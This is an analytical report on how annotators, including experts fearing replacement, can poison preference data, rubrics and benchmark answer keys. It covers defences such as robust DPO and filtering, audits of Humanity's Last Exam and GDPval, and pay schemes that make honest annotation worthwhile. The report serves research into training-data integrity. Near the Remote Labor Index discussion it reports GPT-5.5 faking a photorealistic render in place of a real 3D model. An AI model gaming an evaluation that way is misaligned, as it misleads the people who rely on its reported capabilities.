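Poor demonstrations can affect a model in any proportion, whereas flipped comparisons must outnumber honest ones to reverse a preference. A model trained to imitate examples tends to reproduce the mix it is trained on. If 10% of the demonstrations for the hospital's clause leave out the exemption for data leaks, a model that imitates them faithfully will leave it out about 10% of the time. If 10% of the comparisons were flipped instead, they would still favour including it overall. The developer can later correct the omission with good comparisons, provided they come from someone who knows about the exemption.

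There is some evidence that poor demonstrations do only local damage. When Rando and Tramèr trained models on their altered data by imitation alone, without the later stages of RLHF, the hidden behaviour did not spread to prompts and topics absent from the training data. They cite an earlier attack on imitation training that needed only about 100 examples but affected only specific behaviours. Local damage could still be serious for a developer that hired four specialists to teach one narrow skill.

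Rubrics differ because one rubric scores many outputs. The lawyer's ten-point checklist gives four points for the exemption and one for plain wording. If both drafts deserve the other five points, the clumsy draft A, which includes the exemption, scores nine, and the polished draft B, which omits it, scores six. Without the line for the exemption, A scores five out of six and B scores full marks, which reverses the ranking.

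If the training program scores 200 drafts against that rubric, it makes the same mistake in all of them. Scoring another 200 won't average the mistake out, and only rubrics by other lawyers can. Suppose the model learns from many rubrics for similar clauses, some with the exemption and some without, and each rubric's score counts as a percentage. Drafts with the exemption will still score higher on average until about 64% of the rubrics omit it. A specialist who writes all the rubrics in her field can pass that threshold alone.

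No experiment seems to have measured how deliberately poor rubrics affect a trained model. The closest evidence is on wrong answer keys, which, like rubrics, are used to grade every attempt at a question. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies models that are rewarded when their answer matches the key. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose. Losses were measurable at 20–30%, and no share was clearly safe. On problems from a difficult mathematics competition, training with only wrong keys lowered accuracy by 11.4% compared with clean data.

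A poor rubric could do more harm than a wrong answer key because a rubric without the exemption rewards bad drafts that the model writes often. With a wrong key, the model mostly goes unrewarded, since it rarely gives the particular wrong number. But a poor rubric could also do less harm, because most of the lawyer's checklist is still correct and another lawyer can check its ten lines in a few minutes, which protects all 200 scores.

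### Training methods that tolerate bad answers

Developers can change the training method so that bad answers do less harm. *PORT* (2026) groups most of these methods into three families: those that reduce the effect of every answer, those that remove suspicious pairs, and those that give suspicious pairs less weight. Nearly all of the methods were designed for ordinary mistakes.

Robust DPO uses an estimate of the flip rate to subtract the expected effect of the flips. If L(A over B) is the usual training penalty when an annotator recorded a preference for A, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected penalty as

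[(1 − e) × L(A over B) − e × L(B over A)] / (1 − 2e)

At a flip rate of 10%, the formula gives 1.125 times the ordinary penalty minus 0.125 times the penalty for the opposite answer. With enough data, it recovers the original preference of 0.8 from the observed 0.74. At 40%, the two multipliers are 3 and 2, so small chance variations in the data have much larger effects. At 50%, the formula divides by zero because the answers contain no information.

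The correction assumes that the developer knows the flip rate and that the rate is the same in every field. In the contracts example, a developer who knew that 3% of all answers were flipped would enter e = 0.03. The correction would then move the preference in contracts from 0.440 to 0.436, slightly further in the wrong direction. In fields with honest feedback, it would raise the preference from 0.80 to 0.82, making the model slightly overconfident.

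The benefit of robust DPO is uncertain even on ordinary data. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on four public data sets and scored the results with a separate reward model. Robust DPO averaged lower than plain DPO on all four. Those data sets surely contain mistakes, but perhaps not the evenly spread kind that robust DPO corrects.

Newer methods assess each pair separately. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model's current preference to classify the rater's choice as probably right, probably flipped or too close to call. It then reinforces, reverses or largely neutralises that choice. Across 57 combinations of data, model and test, it won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO, while the next-best method won 55.5%.

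The method's weakness is that it works only if the model can already distinguish good feedback from bad. It starts with ordinary DPO and makes corrections only later. If 60% of the answers about contracts are flipped, the model may learn the wrong preference in the early phase and then treat the honest 40% as mistakes. The published average doesn't show whether this happens, since it comes mainly from public data without a hostile group.

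Giving less weight to suspicious pairs has a similar limit. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that models ranked correctly in the experiment by Cho, Kim and Kim. Dr.DPO, an earlier method, gives less weight to pairs that appear unreliable. Their method, GAPO, gives less weight to pairs whose preference weakens sharply after a small unfavourable change to the model.

| Flips added to the training data | Plain DPO | Dr.DPO | GAPO |
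|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% random | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 |
| 20% random | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| 40% random | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 |
| 10% length-dependent | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% length-dependent | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 40% length-dependent | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

Both methods help a lot at 10% length-dependent flips. At 20%, Dr.DPO does worse than plain DPO, and at 40% it does clearly worse than guessing. GAPO keeps its advantage at higher flip rates than Dr.DPO does, but has none left at 40%. A method that relies on answers consistent with the rest of the data will rely on the wrong pattern if that pattern is common enough.

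GAPO is also far from identifying which pairs are flipped. When 20% of pairs were flipped at random, only 30% of the fifth it weighted lowest were flipped. GAPO reduced the damage from flips but did not undo it. Cho, Kim and Kim used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on data with 20% random flips, and the model won 27.8% of comparisons on a standard test of chat responses, compared with 35.7% when trained on the original data.

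Filtering removes suspicious pairs before training. Yeh and Li compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data and got the best overall results from a committee of six public reward models. They deleted a pair if more than half of the models gave a higher score to the response that the annotator had rejected. The trained model's average score rose from 6.0 to 7.3 on HH-RLHF and from 6.3 to 8.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, and rose much less on the other two data sets.

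How the suspicious answers were handled mattered a lot. When Yeh and Li reversed them in PKU-SafeRLHF instead of deleting them, the score fell from 6.3 to 3.2. Deleting only the pairs on which all six reward models opposed the annotator also lowered it, to 3.3. In another data set, many of the pairs the committee rejected had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, so there was no right answer to restore. When a method required the developer to choose how much to delete, deleting 20–30% usually worked best.

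A committee is likely to help least with expert data. Six reward models trained on general conversations may all score the polished contract without the exemption above the lawyer's correct answer, and the committee would then delete the lawyer's answer. It might also remove honest disagreement. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they could not measure how many bad answers their filters caught or how many good ones they removed, because nobody knows the true answers in these data sets. A developer could check on a small scale by having trusted lawyers review a sample of the deleted pairs.

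*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence designed specifically for hostile flips. The developer sets an upper limit, K, on the number of flips, and the method removes the K pairs that could do the most damage if flipped, without trying to work out which answers are false. A gentler version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. The paper proves limits on how far any set of up to K flips can then move the model, although the proofs cover a simplified class of models and the tests on more complex ones are preliminary.

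The method that provides this guarantee deletes informative pairs even if every answer is honest. To guard against the 3,000 flips in the contracts example, a developer would have to delete 3,000 pairs, and in the worst case most of them would come from the 5,000 about contracts. The developer would also need to know roughly how many flips to expect, and nobody has measured that for workers whose jobs are at risk. If the developer can instead find the annotator responsible, it can remove her answers and retrain without discarding so much of her colleagues' work.

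## How poor expert work distorts evaluations of AI systems

A few bad answers in the training data may hardly affect a model, because honest answers outweigh them. But a wrong answer key or an unfair grade in a test changes the model's score directly, and people rely on that score when they decide whether to buy the model, release it or hand a job over to it. Experts can make the score too low or too high, depending on which part of the test they get wrong, and the error isn't always in the direction that a worker who fears replacement would want.

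| What goes wrong (invented examples) | AI's true score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key is wrong on 10% of questions | 90% | 81% |
| 10% of votes always go to the human's work | 50% | 45% |
| The human baseline is careless on 20% of tasks | 40% | 50% |
| 80% of test tasks are routine, but only half of real ones are | 55% | 70% |
| 80% of test tasks are difficult, but only half of real ones are | 55% | 40% |

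### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the answer key is wrong on 10% of the questions. On the questions with a correct key, the model earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the total marks. On the rest, its correct answers are marked wrong, and it earns a mark only if its own mistake matches the one in the key. Mistakes rarely match when there are many possible answers. If every question were true or false, they would always match, and the model would score 82%.

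If 10% of an answer key is wrong, a perfect model's score drops by ten points, while the score of a model that is right half the time drops by five, to 45%. Errors in the key therefore lower the best models' scores the most and make good models look more alike than they are. They seldom change the ranking, unless one model has learned the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key, perhaps from the same outdated textbook.

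This problem has affected Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions that developers widely use to compare their best models. The questions came from nearly 1,000 experts, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes and told contributors to submit only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong.

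A question with a wrong answer key passes that filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 got through to human reviewers. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong answer key through honest error, and all of those got through, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%. The reviewers would have had to catch them, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to check every solution in full.

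FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, later audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports. The exam's organisers put the figure at about 18% for a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. They argue that one reviewer may not know the decades-old paper that justifies an answer, and that some questions draw on contributors' own unpublished experiments. They estimated an error rate of 15.4% for the whole public set, after students from leading American universities had worked through samples of 200 questions. The question writers helped settle disputes over the answers,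 which may have lowered that estimate.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They confirmed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation attached to an answer, which isn't scored. Models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Over the whole set, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3%, and no model overtook another. For most models, the overall gain was about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, which implies that about a quarter of the questions used in the comparison had changes that could affect the score.

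These corrected scores may be slightly too high. Zhai and colleagues used AI models' own answers to help find suspicious questions, so they were more likely to notice a wrong answer key that lowered the models' scores than one that matched a mistake the models share. They also work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were in the comparison, although Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained no more from the corrections than most of its rivals.

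The exam's organisers paid people to report errors, removed questions that a web search could answer, and planned a regularly updated version. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions. Scores on the original exam have kept rising, and by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 53%, a record at the time, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. If 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%, so Fable 5 was about 32 points below the highest score such a model could get, rather than 47.

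Nobody has suggested that the contributors were trying to protect their jobs. One of the wrong answer keys was for a question about a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The question was how often a model would accept its own drafts. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, but the key gave a lower figure because rounding differs slightly between computer operations. This looks like an engineer's honest mistake, though an expert who wanted models to fail could have written the same key.

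### Graders who favour human work

Many professional tasks have no single right answer, so a developer has to ask experts whether the AI's work or a human's is better. If 10% of votes go to the human's work whatever its quality, the AI can win only among the other 90%. A model that would win half the comparisons if every vote were based on quality then wins 0.9 × 50% = 45%, and one that would win 80% wins 72%.

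OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) depends on experts' votes. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten applicants were accepted. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

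Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, with a tie counted as half agreement. Choosing at random between the two pieces would give 50%. OpenAI also showed a sample of tasks that GPT-5 had lost to further experts, who preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this roughly matches the graders' ordinary rate of disagreement. This similarity does not rule out bias, since a second group from the same occupation may share the first group's prejudices.

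Removing the labels did not fully hide who had produced each piece of work. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A lawyer who recognised the AI's draft could mark it down, and with agreement at 71%, one more unfavourable vote would not look unusual.

A grader can lower an AI's score without choosing work she thinks is worse, by giving ties to the human. The best GDPval score in the first results, 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, counted ties as successes for the AI. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. That score consists of 60% wins and 14% ties, so it would have been 60% if graders had given every tie to the human. The same change would have cut the score of another version of GPT-5.2 from 71% to 50%. Each of those votes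 would be easy to defend, and a grader might cast them without noticing a bias.

Grading can also be biased in the AI's favour. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on formatting and slide layout. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about what encourages the graders to judge as a paying customer would, rather than by appearance. If a hurried lawyer prefers the AI's draft of the hospital's clause because it is polished, even though it has no exemption for data leaks, the model looks better than it is.

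For OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, physicians wrote the marking criteria and an AI model does the marking. The 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries, wrote criteria for judging replies in 5,000 conversations about health. When physicians marked some of the replies themselves, they often disagreed, and the AI marker agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. Poor criteria can make scores too high or too low. A model's score is too high if it omits an important warning that the physician left off the list, and too low if it loses marks for omitting something unnecessary that she required.

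### Experiments with AI labels

Graders might mark down AI work because AI made it. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, tested this with rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. Raters could not tell human text from AI text without labels, but with labels they favoured the text marked as human by more than 30% on the study's preference score. They did so even when the researchers had swapped the labels, so the quality of the writing cannot explain the result.

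*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews similar findings for paintings, music and news headlines. In one experiment, an AI label lowered people's ratings even though they said they could not tell AI works from human ones. In another, people rated an image before they knew who had made it, then lowered their rating when they learned that AI had. The usual explanation is that people value the effort behind a work and its connection to a human maker. These qualities matter a lot in a painting but perhaps very little in a contract clause, so the results may overstate how biased a lawyer would be when grading drafts.

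An AI label also doesn't lower ratings in every study. Todasco and Cesare (*Know Your Author*, 2026) gave 254 people one of two very short stories, labelled as written by a human, labelled as written by AI, or with no author given. The AI label did not lower the average rating, but it changed how much effort readers thought had gone into the story. People with a better opinion of AI were also more willing to recommend a story with the AI label. With about 85 people per label, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

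These experiments provide little evidence about professionals, because they mostly tested general audiences who had no particular reason to fear for their income. GDPval's graders, by contrast, judged work from their own occupation. None of this research, including GDPval, measured whether a threat to graders' livelihoods changed their grades, though it is reasonable to presume that it would. Researchers could test this by giving lawyers the same clauses with randomly assigned labels and separately asking how much of their income they expect to lose to AI.

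### A weak baseline makes the AI look better

Poor grading can raise or lower an AI system's score, but poor work on the human baseline raises it. Suppose a system would match or beat competent lawyers on 40% of drafting tasks. If the lawyers who write the baseline rush one task in five, and the system matches or beats their rushed work 90% of the time, its score rises to 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%. A hospital's managers might take that as evidence that the system is as good as their lawyer, and replace her sooner.

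A lawyer who wants an AI to do badly in a comparison with human work has reason to write the best clause she can. If she spends a day on a clause she would normally draft in an hour, the baseline will be better than ordinary practice and the AI will look worse than it is. Careless baselines are more likely to come from low pay or haste than from sabotage. But she may not know how the developer will use her clause. If she writes a bad one because she thinks it is a demonstration for training, and the developer later uses it as a baseline, the AI will look better by comparison, which strengthens the case for replacing her.

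Experts who exaggerate how long their work takes also make AI seem to save more time than it does. The professionals in GDPval reported their own times, which other experts then checked, and the average for the public tasks was 404 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who has GPT-5 try a task, reviews the result for 109 minutes, and does the work herself if it isn't good enough, which happens 61% of the time. If GPT-5 takes about five minutes, the average total is 5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, so she finishes 1.12 times as fast as she would without AI. If the true average without AI were 303 minutes, she would finish only 1.01 times as fast.

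HealthBench's physicians wrote their own replies for comparison. They could improve on replies from September 2024 models but generally not on those from April 2025 models. Physicians don't normally write long replies to strangers in a chat window, so this baseline may be weak for reasons unrelated to effort.

### Work that clients had already bought

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mostly avoids the problem of deliberately poor work by using work that people had done before the test existed. It collected 240 projects, such as animations, floor plans and product designs. About five in six came from freelancers' past jobs, and the rest were commissioned or found online. The freelancers had done those past jobs for paying clients before they knew about the test, so they could not have done them badly to influence it.

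A freelancer could still choose which work to hand over. The researchers paid an average of $41 for each sample, while the average project had cost $633, so some freelancers may have preferred to sell their less impressive work. The researchers kept fewer than half of the 550 projects they first collected, which probably removed the worst, but a project can meet every requirement and still be mediocre by its maker's standards.

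The grading is less well protected than the baseline. Graders know which piece is the reference, so the effects found in the label experiments could apply. They spent an average of 11 minutes judging projects that had taken people 29 hours. Three graders judge each project by majority vote. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but the best system in the first results succeeded on just 2.5% of projects, and two graders who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore very weak evidence of whether graders would agree on good AI work, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as AI systems produce more complex work.

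Compared with a single grader, a majority vote reduces the bias from hostile graders when the AI's work is clearly good enough, but increases it when the decision is close. Suppose three graders judge each project, and one grader in ten always rejects the AI's work. If the work is clearly good enough, the honest graders will all accept it, so it fails only when at least two of the three are hostile. This happens about 3% of the time, compared with 10% for a single grader. If the decision is so close that an honest grader would accept the work half the time, each grader has a 45% chance of accepting it, and the chance of a majority is only 42.5%.

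The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026, so there are probably more close cases now. The original researchers rechecked every piece of AI work that the graders had accepted, which catches overly generous grading but would not catch unfair rejections.

Replacing the experts with an AI judge would remove their motive to protect their jobs, but AI judges can be less accurate when they grade stronger models. The Center for AI Safety tuned an AI judge until it matched human graders on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, while human graders gave them 6.25% and 8.33%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a photorealistic picture of a bathroom, while the actual 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file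 and inspect it to discover this, which AI systems still do unreliably. GDPval's GPT-5-based automated grader likewise agreed less well with human experts when it judged OpenAI's stronger models.

### Tasks that don't represent the job

Experts' choice of tasks can make a test misleading even when its answer keys are correct and its graders are fair. Suppose an AI system succeeds on 80% of routine contracts and 30% of difficult ones. If a lawyer's real work is half of each, the system can do 55% of it. The system would score 70% on a test with 80% routine contracts, and 40% on one with 80% difficult contracts.

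Experts can make a test easier or harder through their choice of cases, without writing any false answers. A lawyer who wants the AI to look incapable could contribute her strangest cases. Test designers sometimes ask for hard cases themselves. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, admitted only questions that models failed. Revisions to Mercor's APEX-Agents, a test in banking, consulting and corporate law, also made its tasks harder for models. Brand and Burnham could not tell how far the revisions had moved the tasks away from ordinary work.

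A professional who withholds what her job involves may have the opposite effect, making the job look easier to automate than it is. If the lawyer writes a task that contains every relevant fact, she leaves out the work of finding out what the client needs. Most GDPval tasks are like this. When OpenAI rewrote some with prompts 42% as long, omitting details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team.

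### Tests of dangerous capabilities

An error that lowers every model's score equally does little harm to someone choosing between two models. It matters more for safety decisions, because a developer or regulator may compare a score with a fixed threshold. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index ranked models almost correctly but roughly tripled GPT-5.5's score, so it could help a buyer choose a model but would be useless for deciding whether a model had exceeded a threshold.

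In a hypothetical example, a developer tests whether its model can solve laboratory problems that would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. It will add strict safeguards if the model scores 80% or more. The model's true accuracy is 88%, but the answer key is wrong on 10% of questions, so the model scores about 79% and goes on sale without the safeguards. If the threshold were above 90%, the faulty key would keep almost any model from reaching it, however dangerous. Biased grading also makes a model look safer, for example when a biologist refuses to admit that its advice is as good as her own.

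Other faults make a model seem more dangerous than it is. If the biologists who supply the human baseline are careless, a model may appear to outperform experts when it doesn't. The developer might then needlessly withhold a useful system or restrict legitimate researchers, and repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one. Understating a capability is usually the worse mistake, though, because a developer can lift a restriction later but may be unable to undo the harm from a model it wrongly released, especially if anyone can download a copy.

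Experts who fear being replaced could skew an evaluation in either direction. An expert who wants to keep her job has a reason to grade a model harshly on a test of its usefulness. On a test of danger, she might gain by overstating the risk, because a model that looks dangerous may never reach her employer.

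## Paying and assigning annotators so that honesty is worthwhile

Before collecting data, a developer has to decide how to pay its annotators, which tasks to give each of them, and what to tell them. Pay works well against haste, because hurried workers want money or time and the developer can offer both. It works less well on a lawyer who cares what the finished model will do, so the developer has to rely more on how it assigns the work to guard against deliberately poor feedback from her.

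### Hourly pay, piece rates and bonuses

In an invented example, a developer wants 50 pairs of contract drafts compared. A lawyer whose time is worth $90 an hour needs five hours to compare them carefully, or one hour to glance at each pair.

If she is paid $90 an hour, she gains nothing by finishing in one hour instead of five, since she would earn $90 instead of $450. She might work one hour and report five, though, which is one reason Mercor requires time-tracking software. Hourly pay also gives her no reward for thinking harder. If she is paid $9 per comparison, the developer knows in advance what the data will cost and doesn't need to track her time. But she earns $450 whether she takes one hour or five, so hurrying saves her four hours, worth $360.

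The developer can remove this temptation by making part of her pay depend on quality. Honest work is then worthwhile if

d × L > g

where g is her gain from poor work, L is her loss if the developer catches her, and d is the probability that it does. Careful people sometimes fail a check too, so d should be the amount by which poor work raises her chance of a penalty.

Suppose ten of the 50 comparisons are test questions whose answers the developer already knows. The developer pays her $50 for the batch, plus $400 if she gets at least eight of the ten right. If she works carefully and has a 95% chance of getting each one right, she earns the bonus 98.9% of the time. If she only glances at them and has a 50% chance on each, she earns it 5.5% of the time. Hurrying therefore costs her about $373 on average, slightly more than the $360 it saves. If there were only two test questions and she had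 to get both right, the bonus would have to exceed $550 to outweigh that saving.

About one careful lawyer in 87 would miss the bonus through bad luck and receive only $50 for five hours' work. To reduce this hardship, the developer could pay more up front and combine a smaller bonus with the prospect of further work, provided that the bonus and the prospect are together worth about $400 to the lawyer.

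The same bonus does less to deter deliberately bad feedback. A lawyer who works carefully but reverses one answer in ten would still earn the bonus about 85% of the time, so she would lose only $57 per batch on average. That should be enough to deter her if she is one of hundreds of annotators and cares only about money, since she can hardly expect to gain more than a few dollars by delaying the model. It may not deter someone who is angry. Unlike a test-question bonus, the completion bonuses and data ownership discussed earlier give annotators a stake in the system's success.

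### What research on these bonuses has found

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for test questions. The answer must be nearly certain, because otherwise a wrong answer may be honest disagreement. The question must also look like the rest of the work, or annotators will take care only when they recognise a test. The paper suggests using a reward model to find pairs of responses on which it is very confident, then having human experts check the selection.

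That procedure could go wrong with contracts, because a general reward model may favour a polished draft over one with the exemption for data leaks. A lawyer who only glances at each pair would then pass every test question. Lawyers who are not annotating the data should therefore write or approve the questions. Even then, questions with clear answers won't cover close calls, where a lawyer could consistently favour the worse draft without failing a test.

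Liu, Cai and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Each chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were test questions, for a fixed payment and a bonus worth half as much again. The instructions said that the bonus depended on test questions that looked similar to the others. The test questions did look similar for half the participants, but for the other half they openly stated which response to select.

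People who passed the hidden test questions were right on 92.2% of the other pairs, and people who failed them were right on 81.1%. For the obvious test questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Hidden questions therefore seem better at identifying careful annotators, although the groups were small. The experiment had no group without a bonus, so it doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful. The participants also had no reason to want the model to fail.

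An expert could also recheck a sample of each annotator's answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated that this could take 100 to 500 answers per annotator on three of the four data sets they examined, because so many of the comparisons were close. They point out that a company that could afford this could pay the experts to do the annotation instead, but the experts' work would then need checking too.

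Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing some pairs to the same annotator twice. A careful person should usually repeat her answer, while someone who guesses will repeat it only half the time. This is fair to a lawyer with unusual but sincere views, because the developer compares her answers only with her own earlier ones. However, a lawyer who always picks the worse draft will also be perfectly consistent. They designed the method for tired or careless annotators and say they do not assume bad intentions.

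Paying annotators for consistency may reduce carelessness, but it can also change the results by giving some annotators' judgements more weight than others'. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement about harm on 18.6% of prompts.

A bonus for reaching a pass mark gives annotators an incentive to do just enough to reach it. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared this with pay that rises steadily with the measured score. In their model, the developer incurs a loss because it can't observe quality directly, and checking more answers reduces that loss. Going from 100 checked answers to 400 cuts the loss by about 56% with a pass mark and by 75% with steadily rising pay. However, Liu, Cai and colleagues note that a pass mark gives the developer firmer control over the level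 of quality annotators choose.

### Peer prediction

When there are no test questions with trusted answers, peer prediction can pay an annotator according to how well her answer predicts other annotators' answers. In the table, two lawyers separately judge whether a draft is sound, and each cell gives the first lawyer's payment.

| First lawyer's answer | Second lawyer answers "sound" | Second lawyer answers "unsound" |
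|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| "Unsound" | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the first lawyer thinks the draft is sound, she has some reason to expect her colleague to agree. Suppose the chance is 59%. If her colleague is honest, she expects $0.93 for saying "sound" and $0.67 for saying "unsound". If she thinks the draft is unsound and there is a 66% chance that her colleague agrees, she expects $0.89 for saying so and $0.58 for lying. Honesty pays better in both cases, even though the developer never learns whether the draft was sound.

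But two lawyers who always say "sound" get $1.50 each without reading anything. *Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, is the source of these payments and gives $0.91 as the average for honest reports. In its experiment, players in small groups secretly received one of two types of candy, reported which type they had, and earned money that depended on one another's reports. It was the first controlled experiment of this kind, with over 3,000 people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

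When coordinated answers paid more than honest ones, most players coordinated, even though they could see only a summary of the others' earlier reports. Other payment rules discouraged coordination but did not make players honest. When pay did not depend on other players, most were consistently truthful. The experiment was somewhat unfavourable to peer prediction, because honesty took no effort and the instructions said that misreporting was acceptable. Still, it suggests that a developer could make its data worse by adding peer prediction to ordinary pay.

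Annotators can coordinate without planning to. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who mark essays by length or formatting because those are easy to see. Lawyers comparing drafts could similarly all choose the more readable one. The paper proves that if such cues exist, no general scheme based only on annotators' reports can guarantee that honest work pays best. Annotators who consult the same chatbot would also tend to agree, and *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) adapts peer prediction to address this problem.

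Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a version for preference comparisons. A lawyer who compares drafts A and B earns a reward or penalty that depends on two colleagues, who compare each of these drafts with a third draft, C. If she prefers A, she has reason to think B is weak, so she should expect C to do better against B than against A. Her payment is

(her answer × first colleague's answer) − (her answer × second colleague's answer)

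Her answer counts as +1 if she chooses A and −1 if she chooses B. Each colleague's answer counts as +1 for C and −1 for the other draft. Suppose she prefers A and thinks C has a 70% chance of beating B and a 40% chance of beating A. She then expects the colleagues' answers to average 0.4 when C is compared with B and −0.2 when C is compared with A, so she expects 0.6 if she is honest and −0.6 if she lies.

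If all three reverse their answers, every sign changes but the products stay the same, so she again expects 0.6. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work showing that no such scheme can avoid it without further information. This is a serious weakness for a developer whose annotators all want the model to fail, because they would earn full pay for completely false data. An honest lawyer among them would expect −0.6, so the developer would be penalizing anyone who broke an agreement to spoil the data.

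Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding answers that nobody can verify and concluded that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them. Most of the schemes are hard to explain to the people they are supposed to influence. Lehmann also assumes that respondents care only about their reward and not about what happens to their answers, which is doubtful for a lawyer who may lose work to the model. Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, found that in several well-known schemes, most of the stable patterns of behaviour break down when people know more than a yes-or-no report can express, as a lawyer comparing contracts does.

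A simpler scheme looks better if the developer can get even a few trusted judgements. The developer pays a flat rate for most answers and occasionally pays according to how well an answer agrees with a trusted evaluator's. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that this can make honesty an annotator's best choice whatever the other annotators do. The scheme also needs fewer trusted judgements than the peer prediction schemes they compared it with.

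### Annotators who care about the finished model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who misreport their preferences to get a model they like better. It does not consider pay. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting.

One of their examples, retold here with two lawyers, shows how misreporting can benefit an annotator. A model can learn a balanced drafting style, which scores 1/2 for protecting the client and 1/2 for plain wording, or a protective style, which scores 3/4 for protection and 0 for plain wording. One lawyer cares only about protection and the other only about plain wording. If both are honest, the balanced style is worth 1/2 to each of them, and the training method chooses it because its total of 1 is the highest. Now suppose the first lawyer answers as if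 she also disliked plain wording. The balanced style then appears to be worth nothing to her, so its apparent total falls to 1/2 and the method chooses the protective style, with a total of 3/4. She gets 3/4 instead of 1/2, and her colleague gets nothing.

In the worst case, a single dishonest labeler can make one existing method choose a nearly worthless model by pretending to care strongly about something that nobody cares about.

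However, with k labelers, a fully strategyproof method, meaning one that removes every incentive to lie, can achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit in the worst case. With four labelers that is a quarter, and more data doesn't raise that share. The proof uses a result from voting theory that, in essence, a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can ignore what nearly everyone wants.

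Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a compromise based on medians. The developer estimates how much weight each labeler gives to each feature, such as plain wording, and takes the median weight for each feature. If three lawyers' weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.43 and the median is 0.5. If the first lawyer pretends that hers is −1, the average drops to 0.03 but the median stays at 0.5. Because the estimates are uncertain, the developer chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible estimates.

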